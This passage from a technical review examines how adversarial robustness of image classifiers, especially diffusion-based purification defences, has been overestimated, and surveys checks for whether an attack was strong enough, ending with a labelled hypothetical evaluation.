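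The setting $t^*$ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger value means more noise.
2. It runs the diffusion model backwards from $t^*$ to 0. At each step, a network estimates which way to move the image to make it more probable, and the process adds a little fresh noise.
3. It passes the result to the classifier.

For L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set $t^*$ to 0.1 and the step size to 0.001, so denoising took 100 steps. With the usual noise schedule, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, about five times the largest change that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows.

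Adding noise provably brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. More noise also destroys more of what identifies the object, so the noise level $t^*$ is a compromise. The proof does not show that the two distributions are close enough at the chosen $t^*$, or that the denoised image keeps its correct label. An attacker who knows the defence can still look for changes whose effect survives the noise.

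### The 2022 test against unseen attacks

Nie and colleagues presented DiffPure as a defence against unseen threats because neither the diffusion model nor the classifier is trained on attacks. To test this, they attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 1, and stAdv, the flow-field attack, with a budget of 0.05. They compared DiffPure with published results for adversarially trained networks.

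| Defence | No attack | L∞ | L2 | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on L∞ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Training on L2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Training on stAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| PAT with its own LPIPS | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

DiffPure had the highest score in every column. It even scored slightly higher under stAdv than the network trained on stAdv. But the attacker could compute exact gradients for the other networks and only approximate ones for DiffPure.

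Nie and colleagues checked for gradient masking. With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 85.42% accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack and 70.64% under AutoAttack, so they concluded that DiffPure was insensitive to masking. However, Square Attack decides which changes to keep by comparing the network's outputs, and DiffPure's outputs vary from run to run even for the same image. Square Attack may therefore have been less effective because of this randomness.

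### Why the gradient is hard to compute

Suppose that denoising step $k$ turns the image $x_k$ into $x_{k-1}$, and let $J_k$ be the matrix of derivatives for that step. With $K$ steps, the gradient with respect to the attacked image is

$$\nabla_{x_a} L = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\; J_K^{\top} J_{K-1}^{\top} \cdots J_1^{\top}\, \nabla_{x_0} L$$

Each step runs a large neural network. Ordinary software stores the network's internal values from every step until it has computed the gradient, so memory use grows with $K$. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers to this memory use, to gradients that vanish or explode along the chain, and to randomness.

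BPDA avoids the memory limit with the least computation, since it can treat the purifier as the identity function when computing the gradient. This works well for JPEG compression, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the identity function approximates them poorly.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which retraces the denoising path by solving a second equation that also yields the gradient. Its memory use stays constant, but numerical errors can spoil the result. In a one-dimensional example with a known gradient, they showed that the error shrinks with the step size. That example is weak evidence of the method's accuracy for a network with thousands of inputs.

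A surrogate process replaces the long denoising chain with a few larger steps, and the attack differentiates through those directly. Checkpointing keeps the original chain but stores only the image at each step, then recomputes the network's internal values one step at a time while working back through the chain. This gives the exact gradient if the software is correct, but it requires running the purifier once more.

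Randomness adds to the computation an attack needs, because the attacker has to average gradients over many purifications, as in expectation over transformation (EOT). Nie and colleagues averaged over 20 because accuracy stopped falling with more. But averaging removes only random error, so if the adjoint method gives a biased gradient, accuracy will level off while the attack is still weak.

To attack a diffusion purifier with BPDA, *Keep It Real* (2025) trained a separate network to imitate the purifier, which took about 2,000 GPU hours. The paper also notes that a purifier's randomness can cause errors on images that the system otherwise classifies correctly, which makes it harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded.

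### Lee and Kim's re-evaluation

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, retested DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images with WideResNet-28-10 and an L∞ budget of 8/255. They ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged 20 gradients per step. DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy when the attack used adjoint gradients but 46.84% when it used surrogate gradients, so better gradients alone lowered measured accuracy by 27.5 points.

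Robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack with surrogate gradients, almost 17 points higher than under PGD. AutoAttack was designed mainly to test deterministic classifiers, although it has a version for randomized ones. Lee and Kim recommended using PGD with averaged gradients to evaluate diffusion purifiers.

They also tested GDMP, which purifies each CIFAR-10 image four times and guides the denoising so that the result stays close to the input. Its accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA but only 24.06% under PGD with surrogate gradients. The stronger PGD attack also showed that guidance weakened the defence. Under BPDA, GDMP scored about the same with and without guidance, but under PGD the unguided version scored 38.44%, and a version guided by a different similarity measure scored 6.88%.

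Lee and Kim's tests reversed two of the 2022 paper's comparisons. Nie and colleagues had found DiffPure 5.4 points more robust to L∞ attacks than the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data, but Lee and Kim found it more than 16 points less robust than such a network. Nie and colleagues had also reported that purification improved an adversarially trained classifier, but Lee and Kim found that it lowered one such classifier's accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%.

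Some of DiffPure's L2 robustness held up under Lee and Kim's new attack. At a budget of 0.5, they measured 79.45%, close to the 78.58% that Nie and colleagues had reported. However, that is half the budget used in the test against unseen attacks, and the new attack still used approximate gradients.

### DiffBreak and the search for exact gradients

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in earlier software that was supposed to compute exact gradients. Because of a rounding mismatch, the software could give the network a slightly different time value when recomputing a denoising step than in the original run. On one CIFAR-10 image with 100 steps, this error was as large as the correct gradient. Earlier attacks on GDMP had also ignored its guidance, through which the input affects every denoising step.

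The table compares results for WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255. The last two rows count an image as broken if any of 20 purifications leads to a wrong label. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) introduced that rule. The paper's checkpointing was one of the implementations that Kassis and colleagues considered faulty.

| Evaluation | Gradient | Purifications scored | DiffPure | GDMP |
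|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | 1 | 70.64% | – |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | 1 | 46.84% | 24.06% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 1 | 48.05% | 19.53% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | Checkpointing | 20 | 56.25% | 40.97% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 20 | 30.86% | 10.55% |

Exact gradients did no better against DiffPure than Lee and Kim's surrogate when each image was purified once, though Kassis and colleagues ran only 10 attack steps instead of 200. Under the 20-purification rule, their attack left accuracy 25 to 30 points lower than attacks using the earlier checkpointing software did. A programming error in an exact method can therefore weaken an attack more than a good approximation does.

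*ADBM* (2024) also found DiffPure less robust than earlier evaluations had reported. On the larger WideResNet-70-16, Nie and colleagues had measured 71.29% robust accuracy and Lee and Kim 51.13%, but the attack in *ADBM* reduced it to 45.83%.

MimicDiffusion had the largest drop in accuracy. This purifier starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising, so the entire gradient has to pass through the guidance. Computing that gradient requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. The originally reported accuracy was 92.26% on WideResNet-70-16. With the second derivatives included, 27.73% of images were still classified correctly by a majority vote over 128 purifications, and 4.3% were if a single wrong label counted as a failure.

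Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why purification fails. It shows that a gradient attack on the whole system changes the purifier's behaviour, steering it towards images that the classifier mislabels. This contradicts the idea that a purifier is a fixed filter that attackers can only evade. But the theorem describes what the attack optimizes and does not guarantee that the attack will succeed, so the case against purification rests mainly on the experiments.

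### How to score a random defence

The scoring rule matters because a random classifier can be right about an image on one run and wrong on the next. If each purification of an attacked image has a 0.2 probability of leading to a wrong label, a test with a single purification counts the image as robust 80% of the time. This falls to about 11% if any error in ten runs counts as a failure, and rises to about 99% if the defender takes a majority vote over ten runs.

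Kassis and colleagues compared these rules on WideResNet-70-16, again at 8/255, with 100 attack steps and 256 images.

| Purifier | No error in 10 runs | Majority of 10 | Majority of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 17.19% | 39.45% | 47.72% |
| GDMP | 7.03% | 16.8% | 32.81% |

For the scores in the first column, the attack checks ten purifications at every step and stops at the first error, so each image faces up to 1,000 random draws. An image with a 0.3% chance of error per draw would fail about 95% of the time over 1,000 draws. The clean accuracy that Kassis and colleagues report beside these scores, 89.06% for DiffPure, comes from a single purification. Some clean images would also be misclassified at least once in 1,000 purifications, so the attack did not cause the whole drop in accuracy.

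The majority vote allows a fairer comparison with an ordinary classifier. However, the vote is still rerun at every attack step, and some images misclassified in one vote might be classified correctly in the next. Re-scoring the final images with fresh noise would show how often this happens.

Robust accuracy also fell on ImageNet when the attack used exact gradients. Nie and colleagues had reported 44.39% for DiffPure with WideResNet-50-2 at an L∞ budget of 4/255. With exact gradients, the majority vote over eight runs was correct for 29.69% of images, and all eight runs were correct for 12.11%.

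### Attacks outside the Lp family

All of these re-evaluations used L∞ or L2 attacks, so they do not directly test DiffPure's 55.0% score under stAdv. There is little reason to trust that score more than DiffPure's L∞ score, which Lee and Kim lowered by more than 20 points, because both depended on the same adjoint gradients.

Kassis and colleagues reran stAdv with their corrected gradients against majority voting, and found that it could defeat every system they tested on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But it badly damaged the ImageNet images, and they left it out of their main results. The finding undermines the 55.0% figure but does not provide a corrected score for the original budget of 0.05.

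Their main non-Lp attack makes smooth changes that extend over neighbouring pixels, which they expected to survive purification better than pixel-level noise does. A separate small filter for each pixel replaces its value with a weighted average of those around it. The attack optimizes the filter weights together with a direct change to the image. A penalty keeps the LPIPS distance from the original within 0.05, and the attack discards any result that exceeds this limit.

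Even with majority voting, DiffPure kept only 2.73% and 3.13% accuracy on two CIFAR-10 networks and 0% on three ImageNet networks. GDMP never kept more than 0.39%. Because the attack stays within its LPIPS limit, these figures can overstate robustness under that limit by at most 3.13 percentage points. They contradict the claim that purifiers protect against unseen attacks in general because they aren't trained on any attack. They don't show that the L∞ scores are too high, because the attack's smooth changes may exceed the L∞ budget.

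### A misleading sign of working gradients

Defences without diffusion can also mask their gradients and still pass the usual checks. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence, combines predictions from several resolutions and layers of one network. When its developers used gradients to change an image towards another class, the changes looked to people like real features of that class, which suggested that the gradients were informative. The defence also got a high but believable score under AutoAttack.

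*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* found gradient masking in the original tests and concluded that the defence was not highly robust to worst-case changes. It compares the defence to ME-Net, an earlier one that also had interpretable changes but low robustness on CIFAR-10. Recognizable features appear when the attacker may change the image a lot, and a gradient that is useful for finding such large changes can still fail within a small budget.

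### Is randomness a defence or a cost to the attacker?

Nie and colleagues thought randomness contributed to DiffPure's robustness. When they removed the noise from the denoising stage, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. The noise may have protected the classifier or made a badly approximated gradient even less useful to the attack.

Lee and Kim's results support the second explanation for much of the difference. They compared two denoising methods, DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, and DDIM, which normally adds none. Under an attack with direct gradients, DDPM scored 44.77% and DDIM 37.15% at one level of initial noise. With twice as many noising steps, they scored 50.43% and 51.29%. Randomness during denoising raised the score by about 8 points in the first setting and gave no advantage in the second, far less than the 31 points that the 2022 test suggested.

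Whether the remaining benefit is legitimate depends on what the attacker can do. If a system accepts each image only once and draws noise that nobody can predict, the average chance of an error is a reasonable measure. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, object that an attacker may submit the same image repeatedly, so a test with a single purification understates the risk. Kassis and colleagues cite spam and phishing filters as systems where a sender can keep trying. Randomness mainly increases the number of attempts such an attacker needs.

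A majority vote removes most of the unpredictability but keeps the benefit of averaging. As the number of votes grows, the system approaches a deterministic classifier that chooses the most common label. The 47.72% that DiffPure keeps with 128 votes therefore can't come mainly from unpredictability. It may reflect real robustness to L∞ changes, or the attack may still be too weak.

Researchers also disagree about how to attack a randomized defence. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging gradients over all purifications misleads the search, so their attack concentrates on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues reply that the ordinary average works once the software computes the gradients correctly. With correct gradients, the selective attack did worse against GDMP under majority voting, leaving 25.39% of images correctly classified, compared with 16.8% for the ordinary average. But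 it did better against DiffPure when a single error counted as a successful attack, leaving 10.16% compared with 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues attribute the DiffPure gap, which is 18 of 256 images, to chance.

### Newer defences and tests

Exact gradients have become easier to use, but many evaluators still rely on approximations. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) presents a way to compute exact gradients for diffusion purifiers and related defences with limited memory. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests its purifier with BPDA because full gradients would take too much computation. That choice can greatly affect measured robustness. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure's accuracy was 81.45% under BPDA and 46.84% under an attack using surrogate gradients.

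*TARO* (2026) confirms that DiffBreak's smooth attack reduces two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. It reports that its own defence remains substantially more robust, both to direct attack and to images made for another purifier. This test is better than DiffPure's original one because it includes a non-Lp attack already known to work on similar defences. But the defence's developers ran it themselves, with 20 purifications per gradient. Kassis and colleagues used 128 on CIFAR-10 and found that the gradient's random error keeps falling until about 64.

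An attack with correct gradients can still stop too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on images of web pages that AI agents use to make decisions. Its attack differentiates through every denoising step and averages over the random noise. On 20 pages, extending the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15 points (uncertainty range 2.5 to 30).

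## Tests of whether an attack was strong enough (2019 to 2026)

An evaluator can rarely compute the worst case, but can look for signs that an attack missed it. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for this. Each item would have exposed the fault in several evaluations that other researchers later proved wrong. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless called the items "neither necessary nor sufficient". They thought a useless defence could probably pass them all, and some of the strongest defences of the time did not pass every item.

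### What the 2019 checks detect and miss

The simplest check is to double the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds on more images, the original run stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues advise plotting the success rate against the number of steps until it levels off. For L∞ changes of up to 8/255, they expect gradient attacks to level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, though attacks on some defences have needed a million. The number of steps required usually grows with the perturbation budget, so a number that is enough at a small budget may be too low at a large one. They also recommend trying at least ten random starting points. These checks detect a search that needed more steps or a better starting point, but not a fault that every run shares, such as a gradient of zero.

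Plotting accuracy against the budget can reveal some shared faults. A curve that rises must be wrong, because a larger budget allows everything that a smaller one does. A nearly flat curve, like DINOv2's under L∞ PGD, is also suspicious. With an L∞ budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image solid grey, so accuracy better than guessing is impossible whatever the defence. But a plausible curve doesn't prove that the attack is strong, because an attack that misses 30% of the vulnerable images at every budget also produces a curve that falls smoothly.

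An unbounded attack, which can change the image without limit, should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. If it fails, the search isn't working. This check needs only a few images, but passing it is weak evidence that the attack is strong enough at a small budget. A large budget allows many more images that fool the model, so an attack may find one even by following a poor gradient.

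Another check compares the gradient attack with attacks that use less information. The gradient attack should succeed on nearly every image where a gradient-free attack succeeds, or where a transfer attack, which uses adversarial images made for another network, succeeds. Carlini and colleagues recommend making the transferred images on a network as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same network without its defence. They also recommend an attack that uses only the final label, because a defence can block other gradient-free attacks by hiding or rounding its confidence scores.

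If the weaker attack breaks images that the gradient attack could not, the gradient attack certainly missed something, but the evaluator learns less if the weaker attack fails too, because the defence may obstruct both, as randomized defences often do. For randomized defences, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choices and confirming that the attack then succeeds. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* shows why this is useful. A plot of the defence's loss was full of spikes. Fixing the randomness removed most of them but left a significant local minimum, so averaging over the random choices would have solved only part of the attacker's problem.

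Random search needs no gradient. The checklist suggests trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. That is nearly exhaustive when the attack only rotates and shifts the image, but when the attack has thousands of parameters, it can expose only a badly broken gradient search. A certificate, where available, is more informative because it gives a lower bound on robustness.

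Some researchers treated a list of five common symptoms of gradient obfuscation as a complete test, and concluded that a defence without these symptoms was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They focused on defences that add random noise inside the network, whose apparent robustness often comes from obfuscation. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that such checklists give mostly yes-or-no answers and don't explain what has happened to the loss surface. It proposes several measures of how much a network masks its gradient, all of which take little compute.

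### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, tried to automate these checks. They noted that evaluations of 13 defences published after the 2019 guidance had again overestimated robustness, and thought researchers neglected the advice because it was hard to apply. Their six indicators mostly use information that the attack already produces, and none requires a gradient-free attack.

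| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty operation when computing the gradient (BPDA) |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over random draws (EOT) |
| Silent success | The final image fails, but an earlier one fooled the classifier | Return the best image found |
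| Incomplete optimization | The loss is still improving in the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the substitute used for the search but not the real system | Attack a closer approximation of the whole system |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

To detect unstable predictions, they compute the loss $L_0$ at the image and the losses $L_1, \ldots, L_{100}$ at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001. The indicator is

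$$V = \min\left(1,\; \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_i - L_0}{L_0}\right|\right)$$

In their tests, $V$ averaged 0.41 and 1.00 on two defences with noisy losses and at most 0.03 on the other networks, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

For incomplete optimization, let $\hat{L}_i$ be the best loss found by step $i$ of an attack with $n$ steps. The indicator is the share of the total improvement that came in the last ten steps:

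$$D = \frac{|\hat{L}_n - \hat{L}_{n-10}|}{\max_i \hat{L}_i - \min_i \hat{L}_i}$$

If the loss improved by 1.5 in total and by 0.06 in the last ten steps, $D$ is 4%, which is above their threshold of 1%. A ten-step attack that makes any progress has a $D$ of 100%, because its last ten steps are the whole run.

Silent success is a programming fault in which an attack finds an adversarial image but moves past it and returns a later image that the classifier labels correctly. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). A warp or snow attack built on such code has the same fault.

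They recommend checking for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on about ten images before running the attack, since either would make a full run pointless. After the run, the evaluator looks for silent success, incomplete optimization and transfer failure, fixes any problems and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and no indicator points to a cause, the evaluator tries an unconstrained attack on about ten images.

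The next table shows their results for seven defences, with 100 images each. It also gives accuracy under two versions of APGD.

| Defence | Failures in the original evaluation | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained attack failure | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization, unconstrained attack failure | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
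| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained attack failure | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained attack failure | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
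| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained attack failure | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Defensive distillation shows why no single check is enough. It saturates the network's last layer, which leaves the attack without a usable gradient. $D$ was zero, so the attack appeared to have converged, but the measured accuracy under attack was about 95 points too high. Running the attack on the logits instead of the final probabilities fixed this.

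Other evaluations failed because of poor attack settings. The original attack on ensemble diversity took only ten steps, and increasing this to 100 reduced accuracy from 48% to 0%. For Turning a Weakness into a Strength and deep neural rejection, the two defences that detect and reject suspicious images, the original PGD attack didn't normalize the gradient, so a small gradient produced a tiny step.

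At least one of the two versions of APGD reduced accuracy to 3% or less on four of the seven defences, but neither reduced it below 12% on the other three, whose gradients were noisy or missing. Adding APGD's step-size rule to a held-out attack is therefore not always enough, because the rule can correct a bad step size but can't supply a missing gradient.

Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six published robust networks. They called all six evaluations unreliable because some unconstrained attacks failed on each network. That conclusion may be too strong, because APGD bases its first step on the budget, so an unconstrained run searches differently from a run limited to 8/255. It may get stuck far from the original image, in places that the limited attack never reaches. On five of the networks, the unconstrained attack failed on two to five of the ten images tested. The sixth, from a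 method by Stutz, Hein and Schiele intended to generalize to unseen attacks, is more suspicious because it kept 90% accuracy and the unconstrained attack failed on all ten images.

Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that a defence may trigger none of the indicators and still fail against a stronger attack. They compare this to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't prove that none remain.

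### A test with a planted adversarial example

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test that alters the classifier so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget, then runs the original attack on it. If the attack can't find these examples, its failure on the unaltered classifier is not evidence of robustness.

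The test creates a new two-class problem around each image:

1. It draws many random points inside the perturbation set, usually 999, and one on its boundary. The boundary point is the planted adversarial example.
2. It passes all of them through the original network without its last layer, which turns each into a list of features.
3. It trains a new last layer to give the original image and the inner points one label and the boundary point the other. If the layer can't separate them perfectly, the test skips that image.
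4. It runs the attack on the new classifier, and compares its success rate with that of random guessing.

Most of the network is unchanged, so it should obstruct the attack in much the same way. The researchers also rescale the new layer so that its outputs have the same range as the original logits, because very large or small logits can make an attack fail.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the evaluations of 13 published defences on 512 CIFAR-10 images each. To pass, an attack had to find an adversarial example at least 95% of the time. Eleven of the 13 evaluations failed. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and the team broke the other two.

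For one defence, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because a setting in the evaluation code changed the network's behaviour during the attack. Correcting the setting and increasing the number of attack steps from 20 to 75 raised that rate to 100%, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence used a detector, which the original attack had ignored. An attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector reduced accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

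Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked properly, but the evaluators had aimed it away from the label the network predicted instead of the correct label, so it could turn the network's wrong answers into correct ones. The test did not detect this because its two-class network always labels the original image correctly. In the other, random guessing found a planted example more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to be informative.

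The test can also be too hard. Four attacks that had broken the defences they targeted scored below 95%, so a low score doesn't prove that the measured accuracy is far off. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack finds nearly every planted example, then checking that random guessing does much worse. This gives evaluators some freedom to tune the test until the attack passes, so they should always report the success rate of random guessing beside the score.

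### Comparison with the best known solution

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared attacks with each other instead of with a planted answer. They ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and recorded, for each image, the smallest successful change that any attack found. Together, these changes form the best known solution, which gives the lowest available estimate of accuracy at every budget.

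Let $\rho$ be the network's clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the best known solution reduces accuracy to zero. If $U_a$ is the area under the accuracy curve for attack $a$ up to that budget, and $U_*$ is the area for the best known solution, the attack's optimality is

$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - U_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - U_*}$$

For a network with a clean accuracy of 90% and an $\varepsilon_0$ of 10, the largest possible area is 9. If the best known solution has an area of 3 and the attack has an area of 4.5, the attack's optimality is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 75%. This measure covers a range of budgets, so an attack that works at only one can't score well.

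Each attack had at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. No attack fully matched the best known solution. The highest average on CIFAR-10 was 97.6% for L∞ attacks and 92.9% for L2. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, which all the core attacks of ImageNet-UA use.

Different versions of the same attack also gave very different results. For L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code had an optimality of 90.9%, while the version in the ART library had 26%. ART used five restarts by default instead of one, which exhausted the allowance before the attack could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet, two versions of APGD for L∞ attacks scored 39.1% and 97%, and Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two versions used different losses. Readers can therefore learn little about an attack's strength from its name unless the evaluator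 also gives the code and settings.

An optimality of 100% would only mean that no other attack in the collection did better. All of the attacks follow gradients, so a network with gradients that mislead every attack would make them all look stronger than they are. The benchmark also covers only Lp distances. Its method would work for a warp or snow attack if researchers shared the smallest budget at which any attack had succeeded on each image. Later attacks could then start from the best results so far.

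### An attack with the wrong goal

Even a well-optimized attack can have the wrong objective. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied defences that give every real class a matching dummy class. The network learns to assign attacked images of cats to "dummy cat", which the system then reports as "cat".

Suppose an attack produces logits of 2 for cat, 5 for dummy cat and 4 for dog. The system still outputs "cat", because it treats dummy cat as cat. The usual margin would count this attack as a success, because it compares the cat logit with the highest of the others, and 2 is less than 5. The output changes only when the dog logit exceeds both the cat and dummy cat logits. DAWA therefore lowers both together, giving more weight to whichever is higher. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, one such defence had 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack and 29.52%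 under DAWA.

Running AutoAttack for more steps would not have corrected its objective. The transfer failure indicator probably would have detected the problem, because the attack fools the network's raw output but not the full system. The planted-example test might have missed it, because the test replaces the last layer, which removes the dummy classes unless the evaluator rebuilds them. Held-out attacks have the same problem, because a warp or snow attack with a standard loss also pushes the image towards the dummy class.

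### Which checks carry over to warps, rendering and compression

Pintor and colleagues designed their indicators for any gradient-based attack, including those that compute the altered input from a list of parameters. They tested the indicators on an attack that hides malware by changing the structure of Windows programs and that reduced a detector's accuracy to 26%. They found unavailable gradients, silent success on 12% of the programs, and unconstrained attacks that failed on three in ten. Only the check for unstable predictions needed a small adjustment.

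Checks for silent success and incomplete optimization work unchanged for image warps and 3D poses. The check for transfer failure is especially useful for compression and rendering, where the attacker often optimizes against an approximation of the codec or renderer. The evaluator only has to count the images that fool the classifier with the approximation but not with the real one.

The two gradient indicators are less reliable here. The check for unavailable gradients detects the zero gradient from exact JPEG rounding, but it misses a renderer's gradient that omits the effect of moving outlines, because that gradient isn't zero. Comparing it with finite differences for a few parameters would reveal the missing part. The check for unstable predictions examines only tiny changes, so it would miss the bumps that trap a search over rotation angles, which can appear over ten degrees but not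 over a thousandth of a degree.

The Elastic attack smooths its field of arrows, so if each restart gives every arrow an independent random direction, neighbouring arrows nearly cancel. Smoothing with a Gaussian kernel of 3 pixels reduces their typical length by a factor of about 11, so ten restarts would begin from almost identical images. Giving all the arrows in a large block the same random direction avoids this.

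The unbounded check depends most on the kind of attack. An attacker who can change JPEG coefficients without limit can produce almost any image, so accuracy should reach zero. Unlimited fog or snow can hide the picture completely. The classifier then gives every image the same label, and accuracy should be no better than guessing. With 3D poses, the object may leave the frame or show only its underside, and the correct label may no longer be clear.

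An unbounded warp attack need not reduce accuracy to zero, because a warp can only rearrange colours already in the image. It cannot change a plain blue square, for example. If every arrow points to the same pixel, the warp turns the image into a single flat colour. As a substitute test, the evaluator can create this flat image directly. If the classifier mislabels it, an unbounded warp attack should succeed on the original.

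Brute force remains the best check for rotations and poses, while SPSA and transferred images work with any of these attacks.

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the planted-example test only on L∞ defences. For another attack, the evaluator could draw the inner and boundary points from the attack parameters and compute the altered images from them. This won't always work. With a small JPEG budget, the planted parameters may round to the same image as the inner ones, so the two can't be separated. With rotations, random guessing may find the planted example too easily. For Elastic, the planted arrows should match within large blocks, or smoothing will almost erase the warp.

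### A hypothetical Elastic evaluation

The settings and results in this example are invented. A researcher tests an L∞-trained classifier on 1,000 images of 224 × 224 pixels, using an Elastic attack with a budget of 2 pixels. The classifier labels 800 of the unaltered images correctly. The researcher runs the attack once on those 800, using cross-entropy and 30 steps per image, for a total of 24,000 gradient steps. The classifier still labels 620 correctly, so the researcher reports 62.0% robust accuracy.

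The table lists further checks from cheapest to most expensive. It counts three runs of the classifier as one gradient step.

| Check | Gradient steps | Result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for silent success in the saved run | 0 | 14 more images broken | 60.6% |
| Try warped images already made for another network | 200 | 18 more broken | 58.8% |
| Check for zero or unstable gradients on 10 images | 350 | No fault found | 58.8% |
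| Run an unbounded attack on 10 images with two losses | 4,000 | Cross-entropy breaks 6, margin loss breaks 10 | 58.8% |
| Plant adversarial examples for 100 images | 63,000 | Old attack finds 41, new attack 97, random guessing 6 | 58.8% |
| Try four budgets on 100 correctly classified images | 80,000 | 75, 56, 28 and 5 remain correct | 58.8% |
| Attack all remaining images for 200 steps with the margin loss | 117,600 | 141 more broken | 44.7% |
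| Double the steps to 400 | 178,800 | 9 more broken | 43.8% |
| Run 10 restarts of 200 steps | 876,000 | 30 more broken | 40.8% |
| Run SPSA on 50 remaining images | 5.5 million | None broken | 40.8% |

The first four checks take less than a fifth of the original attack's computation and already show that it was weak. The transferred images fool the classifier in 18 cases that the direct attack missed. In the unbounded test, the classifier mislabels the flat-colour version of all ten images, so a working attack should succeed on all ten. The attack succeeds on only six with cross-entropy loss but on all ten with margin loss, which suggests that the cross-entropy gradient was too small to be useful.

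The researcher then compares the old attack with a new one that uses the margin loss and 200 steps. The new attack finds 97 of the 100 planted examples, and random guessing finds only 6, so the test is neither too hard nor too easy. Accuracy falls steadily as the budget increases from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 pixels. Running the new attack on every remaining image is worthwhile only after these checks.

Doubling the steps breaks 9 more images, and the restarts break another 30. Checking only the number of steps would have left the measured accuracy three points higher. SPSA breaks none of the 50 images it is tested on, so with 95% confidence it would break less than 6% of the 408 that remain, lowering accuracy by at most 2.4 points. A different attack could still break more, and no certificate is available for Elastic.

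The researcher should report robust accuracy of at most 40.8%, with the code, the settings and a list of the images that the attacks did not break. The original figure was at least 21.2 percentage points too high. Any classifier that the paper compares with this one needs the same checks.
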